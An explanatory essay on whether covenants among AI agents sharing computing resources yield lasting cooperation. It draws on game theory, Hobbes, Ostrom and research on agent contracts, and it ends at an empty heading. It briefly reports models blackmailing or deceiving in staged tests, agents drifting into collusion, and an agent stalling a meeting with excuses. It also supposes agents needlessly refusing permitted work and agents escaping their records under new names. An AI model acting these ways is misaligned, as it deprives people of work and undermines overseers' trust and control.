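# Do covenants among AI agents produce lasting cooperation, or mainly extra cost?

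## What a covenant among AI agents is, and the rival claims about it

A covenant among AI agents is a set of mutual obligations that the agents openly accept for a relationship with no fixed end. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a given goal in steps, using tools or messages. Suppose a hospital group, a freight company and a translation agency jointly rent 1,000 processor-hours a week, and each puts an agent in charge of its own jobs. The three agents promise one another never to take more than they need. This promise is a covenant because each agent owes it to the other two, it applies every week from then on, and anyone can read it.

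An agent that breaks the promise and grabs spare hours finishes its owner's work sooner but delays the other two. If all three grab hours, urgent jobs queue behind idle reservations and every owner ends up worse off than if all had kept the promise. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The case is invented, but *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, lists computing power among the resources that agents already share, along with open-source codebases and public databases.

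### Covenant, contract, constitution, enforcement

A contract is narrower than a covenant. It fixes the terms of one exchange and usually a consequence for breach. If the translation agent lends the freight agent 50 hours on Tuesday in return for 60 on Friday, with a forfeit of 20 more for late return, they have a contract that ends when the debt is settled. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies such deals in a game that mixes bargaining with navigation. Its contracts range from ordinary prose, which needs interpreting, to terms that compile into program code. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for formal limits on how much an agent may consume and how long it may run.

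"Never more than you need" would make a poor contract because it doesn't define need. Only the hospital's agent knows whether its overnight job required 300 hours or 200. Economists call an agreement incomplete when it leaves some circumstances open. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that human agreements of this kind rely on a supporting structure outside the text, which people know how to consult when the text doesn't settle a question. A covenant as loose as the one in the example badly needs such a structure, and whether AI agents have anything like it is an open question.

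If the three owners instead paste the same sentence into their agents' instructions, the result is a written constitution, which is a set of rules in text that nothing outside the agent enforces. No agent has promised anything to another. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) formally defines a constitution as a set of natural-language rules, each with a name, some guidance and a priority level. When several rules apply, the one with the highest priority takes precedence.

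Enforcement is any mechanism outside the agent that blocks, penalises or reverses a breach. The software that allocates processor-hours could refuse any request above 400, or it could grant the request, detect the overuse in its log and reduce the agent's next allowance. As *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) explains, specialists call the refusal "regimentation" and reserve "enforcement" for the penalty. Both count as enforcement in the broad sense, since neither depends on the agent's goodwill. An institution consists of the rules and any monitors, records and penalties that support them.

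A covenant can rest on a strict scheduler or on good faith alone. Whether the agents accepted obligations towards each other is independent of what happens when one of them breaks its word. Researchers have mostly varied what happens after a breach, so much of the evidence on covenants comes from studies of contracts, constitutions, norms and sanctions.

The word "covenant" has no settled meaning in this field, and the work that uses it consists almost entirely of proposals and small pilots. Howlett's *The Covenant* (2026) drafts an internet protocol for commerce between machines, with every action traceable to an accountable human. *The Covenant Framework* (2026), a white paper, describes a gateway that checks each action against a policy and responds to violations with a warning, then a slowdown, then suspension. The gateway is meant to work without the agent's cooperation, which makes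 it nearly the opposite of a covenant in the sense used here. One pilot, the Concord of Coexistence, measured drift in agents' wording, not cooperation.

One possible exception is a 2025 study by Dante, which, according to *AgentCity* (2026), repeated a well-known covenant experiment with language-model agents. The agents reportedly reached 100% efficiency with covenants plus sanctions and failed when they could only talk. If that is right, a controlled test does exist, and it favours covenants with penalties. But *AgentCity* summarises the study in only one sentence, which is weak support for such a clear result.

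### From Hobbes to Ostrom

Thomas Hobbes argued for penalties in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He reasoned that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will follow, so without a common power to punish breach, the fear of being cheated is reason enough not to perform. He concluded that people have to set up a sovereign. For the processor pool, this would mean giving the scheduler power to cut agents off and expecting nothing from the promise.

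*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) applied this to artificial agents that learn by trial and error, and argued that Hobbes's premises, such as rational self-interest, fit these agents remarkably well. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) put language-model agents into a simulated world where they could rob one another. Over time the agents formed explicit agreements to obey, and the society moved towards a single sovereign. But the agents made these agreements by giving in to stronger agents during robberies, so they were not covenants among equals.

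The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known reply in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which described communities that manage shared resources for themselves. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) summarises her finding that communities can sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and settling conflicts. In 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner took up Hobbes's phrase in the title of an article on laboratory experiments, "Covenants with and without a sword: Self-governance is possible". Ostrom still saw a role for enforcement, the "sword" of the title. She disagreed with Hobbes mainly about who has to provide it, and argued that the members can do so themselves.

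Computer scientists have been writing institutions into software since about 2001, and in 2012 Jeremy Pitt and colleagues turned Ostrom's design principles into formal axioms that a program can run. Most of this work reveals little about how language models behave. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) observes that researchers in this older tradition assumed their guarantees held regardless of what went on inside the agents, and asserted this by construction instead of testing it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two abilities that a covenant combines: making commitments that overcome the incentive to renege, and building institutions, which range from informal norms to formal legal systems.

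### Three games

Nearly all the experiments use one of three games, or a close relative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Say both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Any payoffs ranked in the same order lead to the same result. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tests language models on three sets of payoffs that keep this order.

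The public goods game extends this to a group. For example, four agents each get 20 tokens and can put any number into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. Each token an agent contributes returns only half a token to that agent, so it always earns more by giving nothing. Yet each agent ends with 40 tokens if everyone gives everything, and only 20 if nobody gives. A single free-rider among three full contributors ends with 50, while the contributors get 30 each.

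A shared-resource game adds the effect of each round on the next. Five agents draw on a stock of 100 units, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a ceiling of 100. They can take 10 each indefinitely. If they take 15 each, 25 units remain and grow to 50, and trying to take 15 each again empties the stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) built GovSim, a set of such simulations for language models, and found that agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22% compared with agents that could. The processor pool is similar, except that next week's 1,000 hours arrive however much the agents used this week. Overuse delays work without shrinking the future supply, so the temptation to overuse is similar but the threat that might restrain the agents is weaker.

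### Four hypotheses, and how each could fail

One hypothesis is that covenants raise cooperation and that the cooperation lasts. If so, the three agents should leave one another more usable hours than identical agents without a covenant, and should still do so a year later, after a tight deadline has increased the temptation to defect, a fourth company has joined and an outage has halved the supply. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, provides a scale on which 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. On this scale, cooperation is durable if the score holds up over many rounds and through those changes.

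A covenant's effect can only be judged by comparison with agents that have none, because some models already cooperate without one. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured cooperation among agents with no manager and no communication. Groups running Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated 96 to 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. A covenant tested only on the first three could hardly raise that rate. The rate does not fully reflect how much agents contributed, since the Claude agents scored 100% while contributing on average 10 of their 20 tokens. Cooperation also depends on the game, and recent models consistently defected in the one-shot dilemmas of *CoopEval*.

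A rival hypothesis is that covenants add effort and change nothing else. The agents negotiate wording, report their use, read each other's reports and have two agents audit the same log, but they still take the hours they would have taken without a covenant. Testing this requires measuring messages, model usage, elapsed time and redundant work per finished task, where redundant work repeats what another agent has done without improving the result. Group size probably matters. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026), a synthesis of existing work with no new experiment, estimates that coordination overhead starts to rise at roughly 7 to 10 agents.

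A covenant with a ledger, a monitor and a voting rule also adds fragility, because each of these parts can break. If the ledger is out of date, the scheduler may suspend the hospital's agent for hours it never used, and if that agent retaliates, the error can lead to a feud. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list punishment cascades and failures of repair among the things that can go wrong in agent groups. To test for this, researchers have to trace each breakdown to its cause and compare the number the covenant caused with the number it prevented.

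The last hypothesis is that agents comply by needlessly refusing work. For example, the hospital's agent might drop its overnight job because a request for 300 hours could look greedy, even though 300 hours are idle. There would be no overuse, but the job would not get done. Anyone who counted only violations would mistake this for perfect compliance.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, offers definitions that keep these outcomes apart. A violation attempt is an agent's choice of a forbidden action. A realised violation is a forbidden action that takes effect. A compliant completion is a task finished without a realised violation, and a safe recovery is a compliant completion that follows a blocked attempt. The distinctions show up in the data. With a detailed written constitution, agents realised no violations in 384 runs; with a software guard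 that checked each action against the original permission, they also realised none. But under the constitution they never tried, while under the guard they tried in 51 runs, and in 44 of those they went on to finish the task safely. A table of realised violations alone would have shown two identical institutions. (Neither was a covenant, and a single planning agent made the decisions.)

| Hypothesis | It fails if | What to measure |
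|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rises and lasts | agents without a covenant do as well, or the gain fades | cooperation score against a no-covenant group, over many rounds, with higher temptation, new partners and shocks |
| Effort rises, behaviour does not change | agents choose differently under the covenant, or the extra effort is negligible | messages, model usage and time per finished task; share of redundant work; change in choices |
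| New points of failure | breakdowns are no more common with the covenant than without | breakdowns traced to the ledger, monitor, vote or sanction; breakdowns prevented |
| Compliance through needless refusal | violations fall while compliant completions hold steady or rise | violation attempts, realised violations, compliant completions, needless refusals |

More than one of these claims can be true at once. A covenant might double the cooperation score, triple the message count and fail outright once a month. Whether it was worth having would depend on what an hour of computing costs and how bad the monthly failure is. Only two of the claims contradict each other, that a covenant changes the choices agents make and that it does not, and they do so only when applied to the same group. The same covenant could be pure overhead for agents that already cooperate and still help agents that do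 not.

### Advocates and doubters

The case for institutions starts from the observation that models which behave well individually can still behave badly as a group. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes this case most forcefully. It argues that training and written instructions may shape only an agent's surface behaviour, that a capable agent pursuing some other goal can treat the rules as non-binding, and that agents which pass every individual check can still drift into collusion. It proposes a "governance graph", a map of who may act, what can be observed, which actions are penalised and how evidence is recorded, designed to make compliance each agent's best option. This is an argument for enforcement, Hobbes's "sword", more than for covenants. Part of the evidence comes from staged tests in which single models resorted to blackmail or deception, and applying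 those results to groups requires a further inference.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also focus on sanctions, in a position paper that was a spotlight at a workshop of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They are interested in what makes a sanction intelligible, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and they deny that agent societies need more punishment. In the processor pool, meeting those standards would mean telling the suspended agent why it was suspended and giving it a way back in.

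Törnberg goes further and wants institutional design to become a distinct focus of AI research. The first of his seven principles is reciprocity, which makes access to a shared benefit depend on contributing to it. He acknowledges that principles drawn from human institutions may not carry over to AI agents, and he calls the effect of rules on agents an empirical question. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) offers some evidence that rules matter. In its simulated governments, the structure of governance affected rule-breaking more than the choice of model did. However, it reports that sufficiently capable models under weak constraints could overwhelm this effect.

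The doubters, many of whom build such systems, suspect that institutions make the process look better without improving outcomes. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes a governance architecture for finance, lists among its limitations that an institution can adopt "the artifacts without the substance". *Alignment as a group property*, the post that presents the Concord of Coexistence, names "institutional theater" as a rival explanation of its results. It says that if agents only appeared more coherent, without becoming more truthful or safer, that would count against the approach. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) warn that persuasive messages can increase cooperation while eroding agents' autonomy and the fairness of the result. For example, persuading a hospital agent to take less than it needs would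 improve the pool's record on overuse.

It can also be unclear who is making the promise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents' identities are transient, so deterrents such as dismissal do not apply to them. An agent that has overdrawn the pool could come back next week under a new name. Copying agents also makes it unclear how many members a covenant has. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a simulation of copied planning software under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was a new supplier with its own duties. Under the second, it was licensed capacity and added no new participant, and under the third, it was a successor that inherited its source's standing commitment. The technical record of the work was identical in all three, and only the obligations and payments differed. If the freight company runs four copies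 of its agent, the software alone does not determine whether the covenant has three members or six. Every task in Gurney's simulation succeeded, so it offers no evidence on what happens when an inherited promise is broken.

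## What theory says about when a covenant pays for itself

Suppose the hospital's agent and the freight company's agent play the prisoner's dilemma every week over spare hours in the processor pool. The payoffs are the same as before. Each agent gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. We can use these payoffs to estimate roughly how many points a covenant between the two is worth, if each agent acts only to increase its own points. Not every language model acts this way, but a covenant that works on such agents doesn't depend on their goodwill.

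### A promise that costs nothing

Before choosing, the two agents promise each other to hold back. Grabbing still earns each of them more whatever the other does, because the promise changes none of the four payoffs.

The promise doesn't carry information either. An agent that plans to grab does better if the other agent expects it to hold back, so honest and dishonest agents have the same reason to promise. Krellner and Han (2023), in *Words are not Wind*, make both points and then look for a remedy that doesn't require a court.

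A promise alone would be enough for an agent that dislikes breaking its word, if breaking it were as bad for the agent as losing at least 2 points. We can't assume that language models have such a dislike. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites work that casts doubt on whether these models have stable preferences.

### Penalties and repeated dealings

Hobbes's remedy was a penalty. If the scheduler fines an agent F points for grabbing and detects a breach with probability p, grabbing from a partner that holds back earns 5 − pF on average, against 3 for holding back. Grabbing therefore has no advantage once pF is at least 2. If the scheduler catches half of all breaches, F has to be at least 4. If it catches a tenth, F has to be at least 20, which is four times the most an agent can earn in a round and may be more than the agent has.

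If the fine is too small, each agent wants to be the only one that grabs. At pF = 1.5, grabbing still beats holding back against a partner that holds back (3.5 to 3), but it is now worse against a partner that grabs (−0.5 to 0).

The scheduler can also wrongly fine agents that held back. If it does so with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ 2. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the minimum fine rises from 4 to 5, and each agent that holds back loses an average of half a point a round to wrongful fines.

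Repeated play can make holding back worthwhile without a scheduler. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, and both agents follow a strategy of permanent retaliation, holding back until the other grabs and then grabbing in every later round. Two such agents each earn 3 per round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so each expects 3/(1 − w) in total. An agent that grabs at once earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good when w is 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5, both choices earn an expected 6 points. At 0.9, holding back earns an expected 30 and grabbing 14.

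Both thresholds rise with temptation. If a tight deadline raises the reward for grabbing alone from 5 to 9, pF has to reach 6 and w has to reach 0.75, so a covenant that held through the quiet months can fail in the busiest week. The argument also requires that the agents not know which round is last. If they both know, both will grab in that round, because no later round remains in which to retaliate. Since they will grab in the last round whatever happens, the threat of retaliation can't deter grabbing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

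The costless promise can be useful when the game is repeated. With w at 0.9, grabbing for ever is also stable, because an agent whose partner always grabs earns 10 points by doing the same and only 9 by holding back first. The pair can end up with 30 points each or 10 each, depending on what each expects of the other. If the partner believes the promise, keeping it earns more than breaking it in the repeated game. A covenant can therefore help agents settle on the better pattern, but only where the prospect of future dealings already makes that pattern worth keeping.

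Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can't retaliate themselves, but others can refuse to deal with a known cheat. Krellner and Han simulated this with 100 players. In each round, two players could make a public commitment to cooperate, at a cost to both, and then played a prisoner's dilemma. Onlookers judged a player only on what it did under a commitment, and sometimes misread what they saw. Players using the most successful strategy committed only with partners in good standing and cooperated only under a commitment. Cooperation passed 70% in nearly all cases where its benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and making the commitment.

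When arranging a commitment cost very little compared with the benefit, players who would commit with anyone became more common. Fakers, who committed and then defected, spread by exploiting them, and overall cooperation fell. The model assumes that everybody knows, without error, who has committed to whom. This is a strong argument for making covenants public, though keeping such an accurate register would be demanding.

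Agents also need a reason to join a covenant. An agent that plans to grab hours will stay out of a covenant with an effective fine, because the fine applies only to members. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) faults earlier models for neglecting incentives to join, and argues that these incentives matter as much as incentives to comply. The pool's owners could give agents a reason to join by giving hours only to members.

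### When the upkeep is worth paying

A covenant can change behaviour and still leave agents worse off. Let c be the points each agent loses per round to negotiating, reporting and checking, and let d be the increase in the share of rounds in which both agents hold back. Each agent gains 2 points when a pair goes from both grabbing to both holding back, so its average net gain per round is roughly 2d − c. This assumes that when the two agents don't both hold back, they both grab.

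If a covenant takes 0.5 points from each agent every round, its value depends on how often the agents would cooperate without it. For agents that would otherwise always grab, d can be close to 1, and each agent's score then rises from 1 to about 2.5 points a round. If 90% of pairs would hold back anyway, d is at most 0.1. Even a perfectly effective covenant then adds only 0.2 points before the 0.5 is subtracted, so each agent's score falls from 2.8 to 2.5. The break-even point is d = 0.25, so a covenant that takes 0.5 points can't raise scores in a group that already cooperates more than 75% of the time. Some of the language-model groups in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* cooperated at least 96% of the time without a covenant. They played a different game, but with a baseline like theirs, a covenant would have to take less than 0.08 points a round to raise scores.

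The simplification flatters the covenant. When one agent grabs and the other holds back, they average 2.5 points, only half a point less than under mutual restraint. If every failure were of that kind, the average gain would be 0.5d − c, and a covenant costing 0.5 could at best break even. (It would still matter a great deal to the agent that had been getting 0.)

One way to reduce the cost is to use the covenant only when there is doubt. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* studies a strategy in which an agent first tries to judge its partner's intentions and proposes a costly commitment only when it isn't confident. In the group where 90% of pairs would hold back anyway, an agent that judged intentions perfectly would need the 0.5-point covenant in only a tenth of rounds. The average cost would fall to 0.05 points a round against a gain of 0.2,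 so the covenant would gain 0.15 points a round instead of losing 0.3. Even with imperfect judgment, an agent that caught all the doubtful pairs could use the covenant in up to 40% of rounds before the cost cancelled the gain.

A one-off set-up cost also matters less the longer the relationship lasts. A cost of 5 points comes to 2.5 a round over an expected two rounds, which is more than cooperation can ever return, but only 0.25 a round over twenty. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* finds this effect in its model of repeated games, where a standing commitment reduces the harm done by a large set-up cost. This is an economic reason to prefer a covenant to a string of separate contracts. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* distinguishes costs that a proposer incurs only once the partner accepts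 from costs it incurs in advance. If half of all partners decline, incurring the cost in advance doubles the cost of each commitment that forms.

How much a covenant can cost also depends on who pays for it. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models a prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which one player may offer the other a deal and pay to arrange it. A partner that accepts and then defects owes compensation, and if the partner refuses, they don't play. Proposers have to do better than both outright defectors and players who cooperate when offered a deal but never pay to arrange one. In a population split evenly between proposers and one of these rivals, proposing is the safer strategy if the arrangement costs less than two-thirds of the gain from mutual cooperation. If proposers insist on sharing the cost, the limit rises to twice the gain. In the example,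 where cooperation is worth 2 points to each agent, the limits are about 1.33 points for a proposer paying alone and 4 points split between the two.

Han and colleagues also found that the compensation has to cover roughly the cost of arranging the agreement plus the cost of cooperating. If the victim collects it only with probability p, p times the compensation has to reach that sum. This is the pF condition in another form. Within these limits, agreements produced more cooperation than punishment without prior agreement, but punishment did better when arranging a deal was expensive and the proposer paid for it alone.

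None of this automatically carries over to coordination problems. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) simulated a coordination game, and for some payoffs paid commitments brought no improvement or left the population worse off.

### Sign-offs, vetoes and copied reviewers

Besides losing its signatories points, a covenant can stop work that should go ahead. Suppose it requires five sign-offs before a large job runs, and each signatory is available 95% of the time. If their absences are independent, all five sign-offs arrive with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of jobs stall even though nobody objects. Accepting any four of the five sign-offs raises the figure to about 98%.

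Reviewers with a veto create a similar problem. If three reviewers each wrongly block 5% of good work, and any one of them can stop a job, together they block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of good work. But they also catch more errors. If each misses 20% of errors and the misses are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%.

That last figure holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Three copies of one model with the same blind spots miss the same 20% that a single copy misses and wrongly block the same 5% of good work, so they perform no better than one reviewer and cost three times as much.

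| Reviewers | Good work blocked | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | 20% |
| Three independent, any one can veto | 14% | 0.8% |
| Three independent, majority decides | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Three copies with identical errors, either rule | 5% | 20% |

The veto and the majority vote trade off what computer scientists call safety, which means that nothing bad happens, and liveness, which means that the work eventually gets done. A covenant that blocked every job would be perfectly safe but have no liveness. Liveness is harder to check because a job that hasn't run yet might still run tomorrow, whereas one overdrawn allowance proves a failure of safety. A deadline solves this, since anyone reading the log can then see whether the job ran in time.

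Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, propose formal contracts between agents that designers can analyse for both properties in advance. They show why this is needed with a simple test in which agents had to schedule a group meeting, and one of them answered promptly but kept making excuses. The instructions had no rule against stalling and didn't say how many participants were enough to go ahead. The other agents booked the meeting in the requested week in 0 to 60% of runs, depending on the set-up. Chugh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much their safeguards would slow agents down.

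Real reviewers are somewhere between fully independent and identical. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then applied a formula from survey statistics, in which k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

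All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli chose a sample rich in items on which people disagree, so agents checking a usage log might do better. Still, the formula gave much the same answer when the task was to compare two responses.

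Using different models helps only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly downloadable judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. A correlation of 0.39 makes a second check much less useful. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, both miss the same error 4% of the time when they are independent, but about 10% of the time at that correlation.

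### Copies, replacements and new names

Shared errors affect the members of a covenant as well as its reviewers. Hadfield and Koh point out that firms may run copies of the same agent, whose mistakes don't cancel out. If the hospital, the freight company and the translation agency use the same model, their agents may all misread "no more than you need" in the same way in the same week, and the pool will have no careful member to compensate.

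Retaliation is a weaker deterrent when agents can shed their records. Let w be the chance of another round and s the chance that an agent's record follows it there. Grabbing gains 2 points now. With probability ws there is another round and the partner knows what happened, and the agent then loses 2 points a round for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. Holding back is worthwhile only if s is at least (1 − w)/w. When w is 0.9, the record needs to follow the agent only 11% of the time, but this rises to 67% when w is 0.6 and 100% when w is 0.5. Members could defend themselves by distrusting every newcomer, but this would also penalize honest ones.

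An owner may replace the freight agent with a newer model next month. An agent that expects to be replaced soon has a w close to 0, even though the freight company will be in the pool for years. The natural solution is to attach the obligation to the owner, who remains after the agent is replaced and has money.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two legal ways of doing this, neither of them simple. One would register every agent to an accountable person or organisation, but few legal systems hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. The other would treat agents somewhat like corporations, with their own assets that a court could seize, which would make F enforceable. Records also need protection. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result that cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down when players can tamper with their records.

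Software also lets agents commit in a way that people can't. Two programs that can read each other's code can both follow the rule "cooperate if your code is identical to mine, otherwise defect". Each then earns 3, and switching to any other program earns only 1, so cooperation is stable in a single round, without fines or future rounds. Moshe Tennenholtz described this in 2004 as "program equilibrium". It requires the rule to be visible in the code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can yet read that way, so the method is better suited to a small, simple program that controls the agent's access to the pool than to the agent itself.

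### What the text leaves out

All these calculations assume that everyone can recognize a breach. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield explain why it is often unclear whether an agreement has been breached. The parties can't foresee every situation, and they may not find it worthwhile to write down the ones they can. Some terms depend on facts that no outsider can verify. Sometimes a party keeps quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal something useful to the other side.

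A covenant that relies on penalties works worst when its terms can't be verified. If the hospital's agent exaggerates its needs, the chance of catching it is close to zero, and no fine is large enough to deter it. Penalising what is easy to measure can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a well-known economic argument that tying teachers' pay to test scores shifts their effort away from everything the tests don't measure. A scheduler that fines agents for unused hours would likewise lead them to fill those hours with pointless work.

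Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention the vase either would walk around it, because she understands the contract to include a duty not to break things and expects a court, her employer or her own conscience to hold her to it. Adding a rule against breaking vases would not fix the robot, because most people would want it to break the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a fixed list of built-in values won't be enough, and that AI systems need a way to consult the norms and institutions around them. Their argument concerns an agent and the person it works for. A covenant among agents with different owners is a harder case, because each owner would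 prefer a different interpretation of whatever the covenant leaves out.

The processor pool should therefore have a way, agreed in advance, to settle what the covenant leaves open, such as a vote, a neutral arbiter or a decision by one of the owners. Each of these adds to c and is another part that can be unavailable.

### The case for voluntary promises

The basic rule of promise theory, which grew out of software for running data centres, is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, calls an attempt to force a duty on somebody an "imposition", and compares it to throwing a ball to a person who isn't expecting it. The receiver may not notice, or may have no reason to catch it. Even a promise achieves nothing until the other side promises to accept what it offers.

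Burgess argues that a written constitution is weaker than a covenant because agents are more likely to keep a constraint they took on voluntarily. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't test it on language models. The claim doesn't apply to limits that the scheduler imposes by refusing requests.

Promise theory is more persuasive on costs. Burgess argues that trust saves effort because an agent checks a trusted partner less. Full assurance through a chain of intermediaries requires every link to promise its part to the others concerned, so the cost grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. In a group with minimal trust, every agent has to make a promise to every other, which means 6 promises among three agents and 90 among ten. If each promise costs its maker 0.05 points a round to track, an agent in the three-member pool loses 0.1 points a round. With eleven members it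 loses 0.5, and with 41 it loses 2, which equals the entire benefit of mutual restraint. A large group can avoid this by having members promise to follow a single shared rule or coordinator, but the group then depends on that rule or coordinator.

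## Laboratory evidence from people who make covenants

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim on groups of people who shared a resource. In some groups, members could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not punish anyone. In others, members could fine one another but not talk. In a third set, members talked once and then had repeated chances to fine one another. A "covenant" in these experiments is an open, mutual agreement that a group reaches by talking, but it lasts only as long as the session.

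### The token game

Eight people each receive 10 tokens every round in one version of the game and 25 in another. They can put any number into a shared pool, and the rest go into an outside activity that pays a fixed 5 cents a token. The pool pays well when it holds few tokens and worse as people add more. Like the processor pool, it resets each round.

In *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, Ostrom (2002) reports that the group earns the most when it puts a total of 36 tokens in the pool. If each person considers only their own earnings, each puts in 8, for a total of 64. Because the pool's return is quadratic, its profit over the outside activity must be proportional to X(72 − X), where X is the total number of tokens in the pool. At 64 tokens the profit is 39% of the maximum, and above 72 the group loses money. The yields below are percentages of that maximum profit.

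The same formula shows that the 25-token game tests the same agreement under greater temptation than the 10-token game. If seven people keep to an equal share of the best total, which is 4.5 tokens each, an eighth with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20. That earns them roughly 2.5 times the profit they would make by keeping to the agreement and cuts everyone else's profit by 43%. With only 10 tokens, they could make at most about 1.9 times the profit of keeping to the agreement.

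Groups that couldn't talk overused the pool, with yields of 34% in the 10-token game and 21% in the 25-token game, though few individuals did what theory predicted. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that participants said they followed rules of thumb, such as putting in more whenever the pool had just paid above 5 cents a token and less when it hadn't. Total use rose until returns collapsed, then fell, then rose again. Ostrom also describes a 1997 simulation in which Peter Deadman programmed software agents with similar rules and got the same swings and the same gap between the two games. Simple programs can evidently reproduce human overuse, but Deadman simulated the condition without talk, so his results don't show whether programs can reproduce what people did once they could make promises.

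### Yields before and after fines

In the conditions with sanctions, participants saw how many tokens each of the others had put in, identified only by a computer number. They could then pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents. The experimenters subtracted all fees and fines from people's earnings at the end. Ostrom's 2002 chapter reports these average yields for the 25-token game:

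| Condition | Yield before fees and fines | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no sanctions | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed sanctions, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| Imposed sanctions, one discussion | 85% | 67% |
| Sanctions the group voted for after a discussion | 93% | 90% |

The right-hand column is needed to tell the hypotheses apart. Imposed sanctions without talk led people to use the pool more carefully, raising the yield from 21% to 37%. But fees and fines consumed 28 percentage points, leaving the groups with less than half of what they would have earned with no institution at all. This result contradicts both the claim that institutions add effort without changing behaviour and the claim that they are worth having.

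Subtracting the fines makes sanctions look somewhat worse than they need to be, because in the laboratory the money from fines disappears. But if the scheduler of the processor pool takes 50 hours from an agent that overdrew, the other two agents can use those hours, and only the work of detecting and punishing the breach is lost. An institution that reuses the fines it collects would fall somewhere between the two columns.

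Talk alone did much better than fines alone. A single discussion more than doubled the yield, and a discussion before every round more than tripled it. Repeated discussion also reduced breaches of the agreement, from 25% of decisions after a single discussion to 13%. People kept promises without penalties more often when the temptation to break them was smaller. With 10 tokens each, groups that talked before every round reached 99% of the maximum, and Ostrom's 1998 paper reports 19 breaches in 368 opportunities in that game, or about 5%.

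The size of these effects is less certain than the table suggests, because Ostrom's two accounts differ. Groups with 25 tokens and no talk earned −3% in the 1998 paper but 21% in the 2002 account, and groups with repeated discussions earned 62% rather than 73%. Repeated talk without sanctions therefore earned more than one discussion plus imposed sanctions, after costs, in the 2002 figures (73% to 67%) but less in the 1998 figures (62% to 69%). So these experiments don't show whether a group that already talks regularly gains anything from imposed sanctions. In both accounts, fines without talk bring no net benefit, and groups that choose their own sanctions do best.

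### Groups that chose their own sanctions

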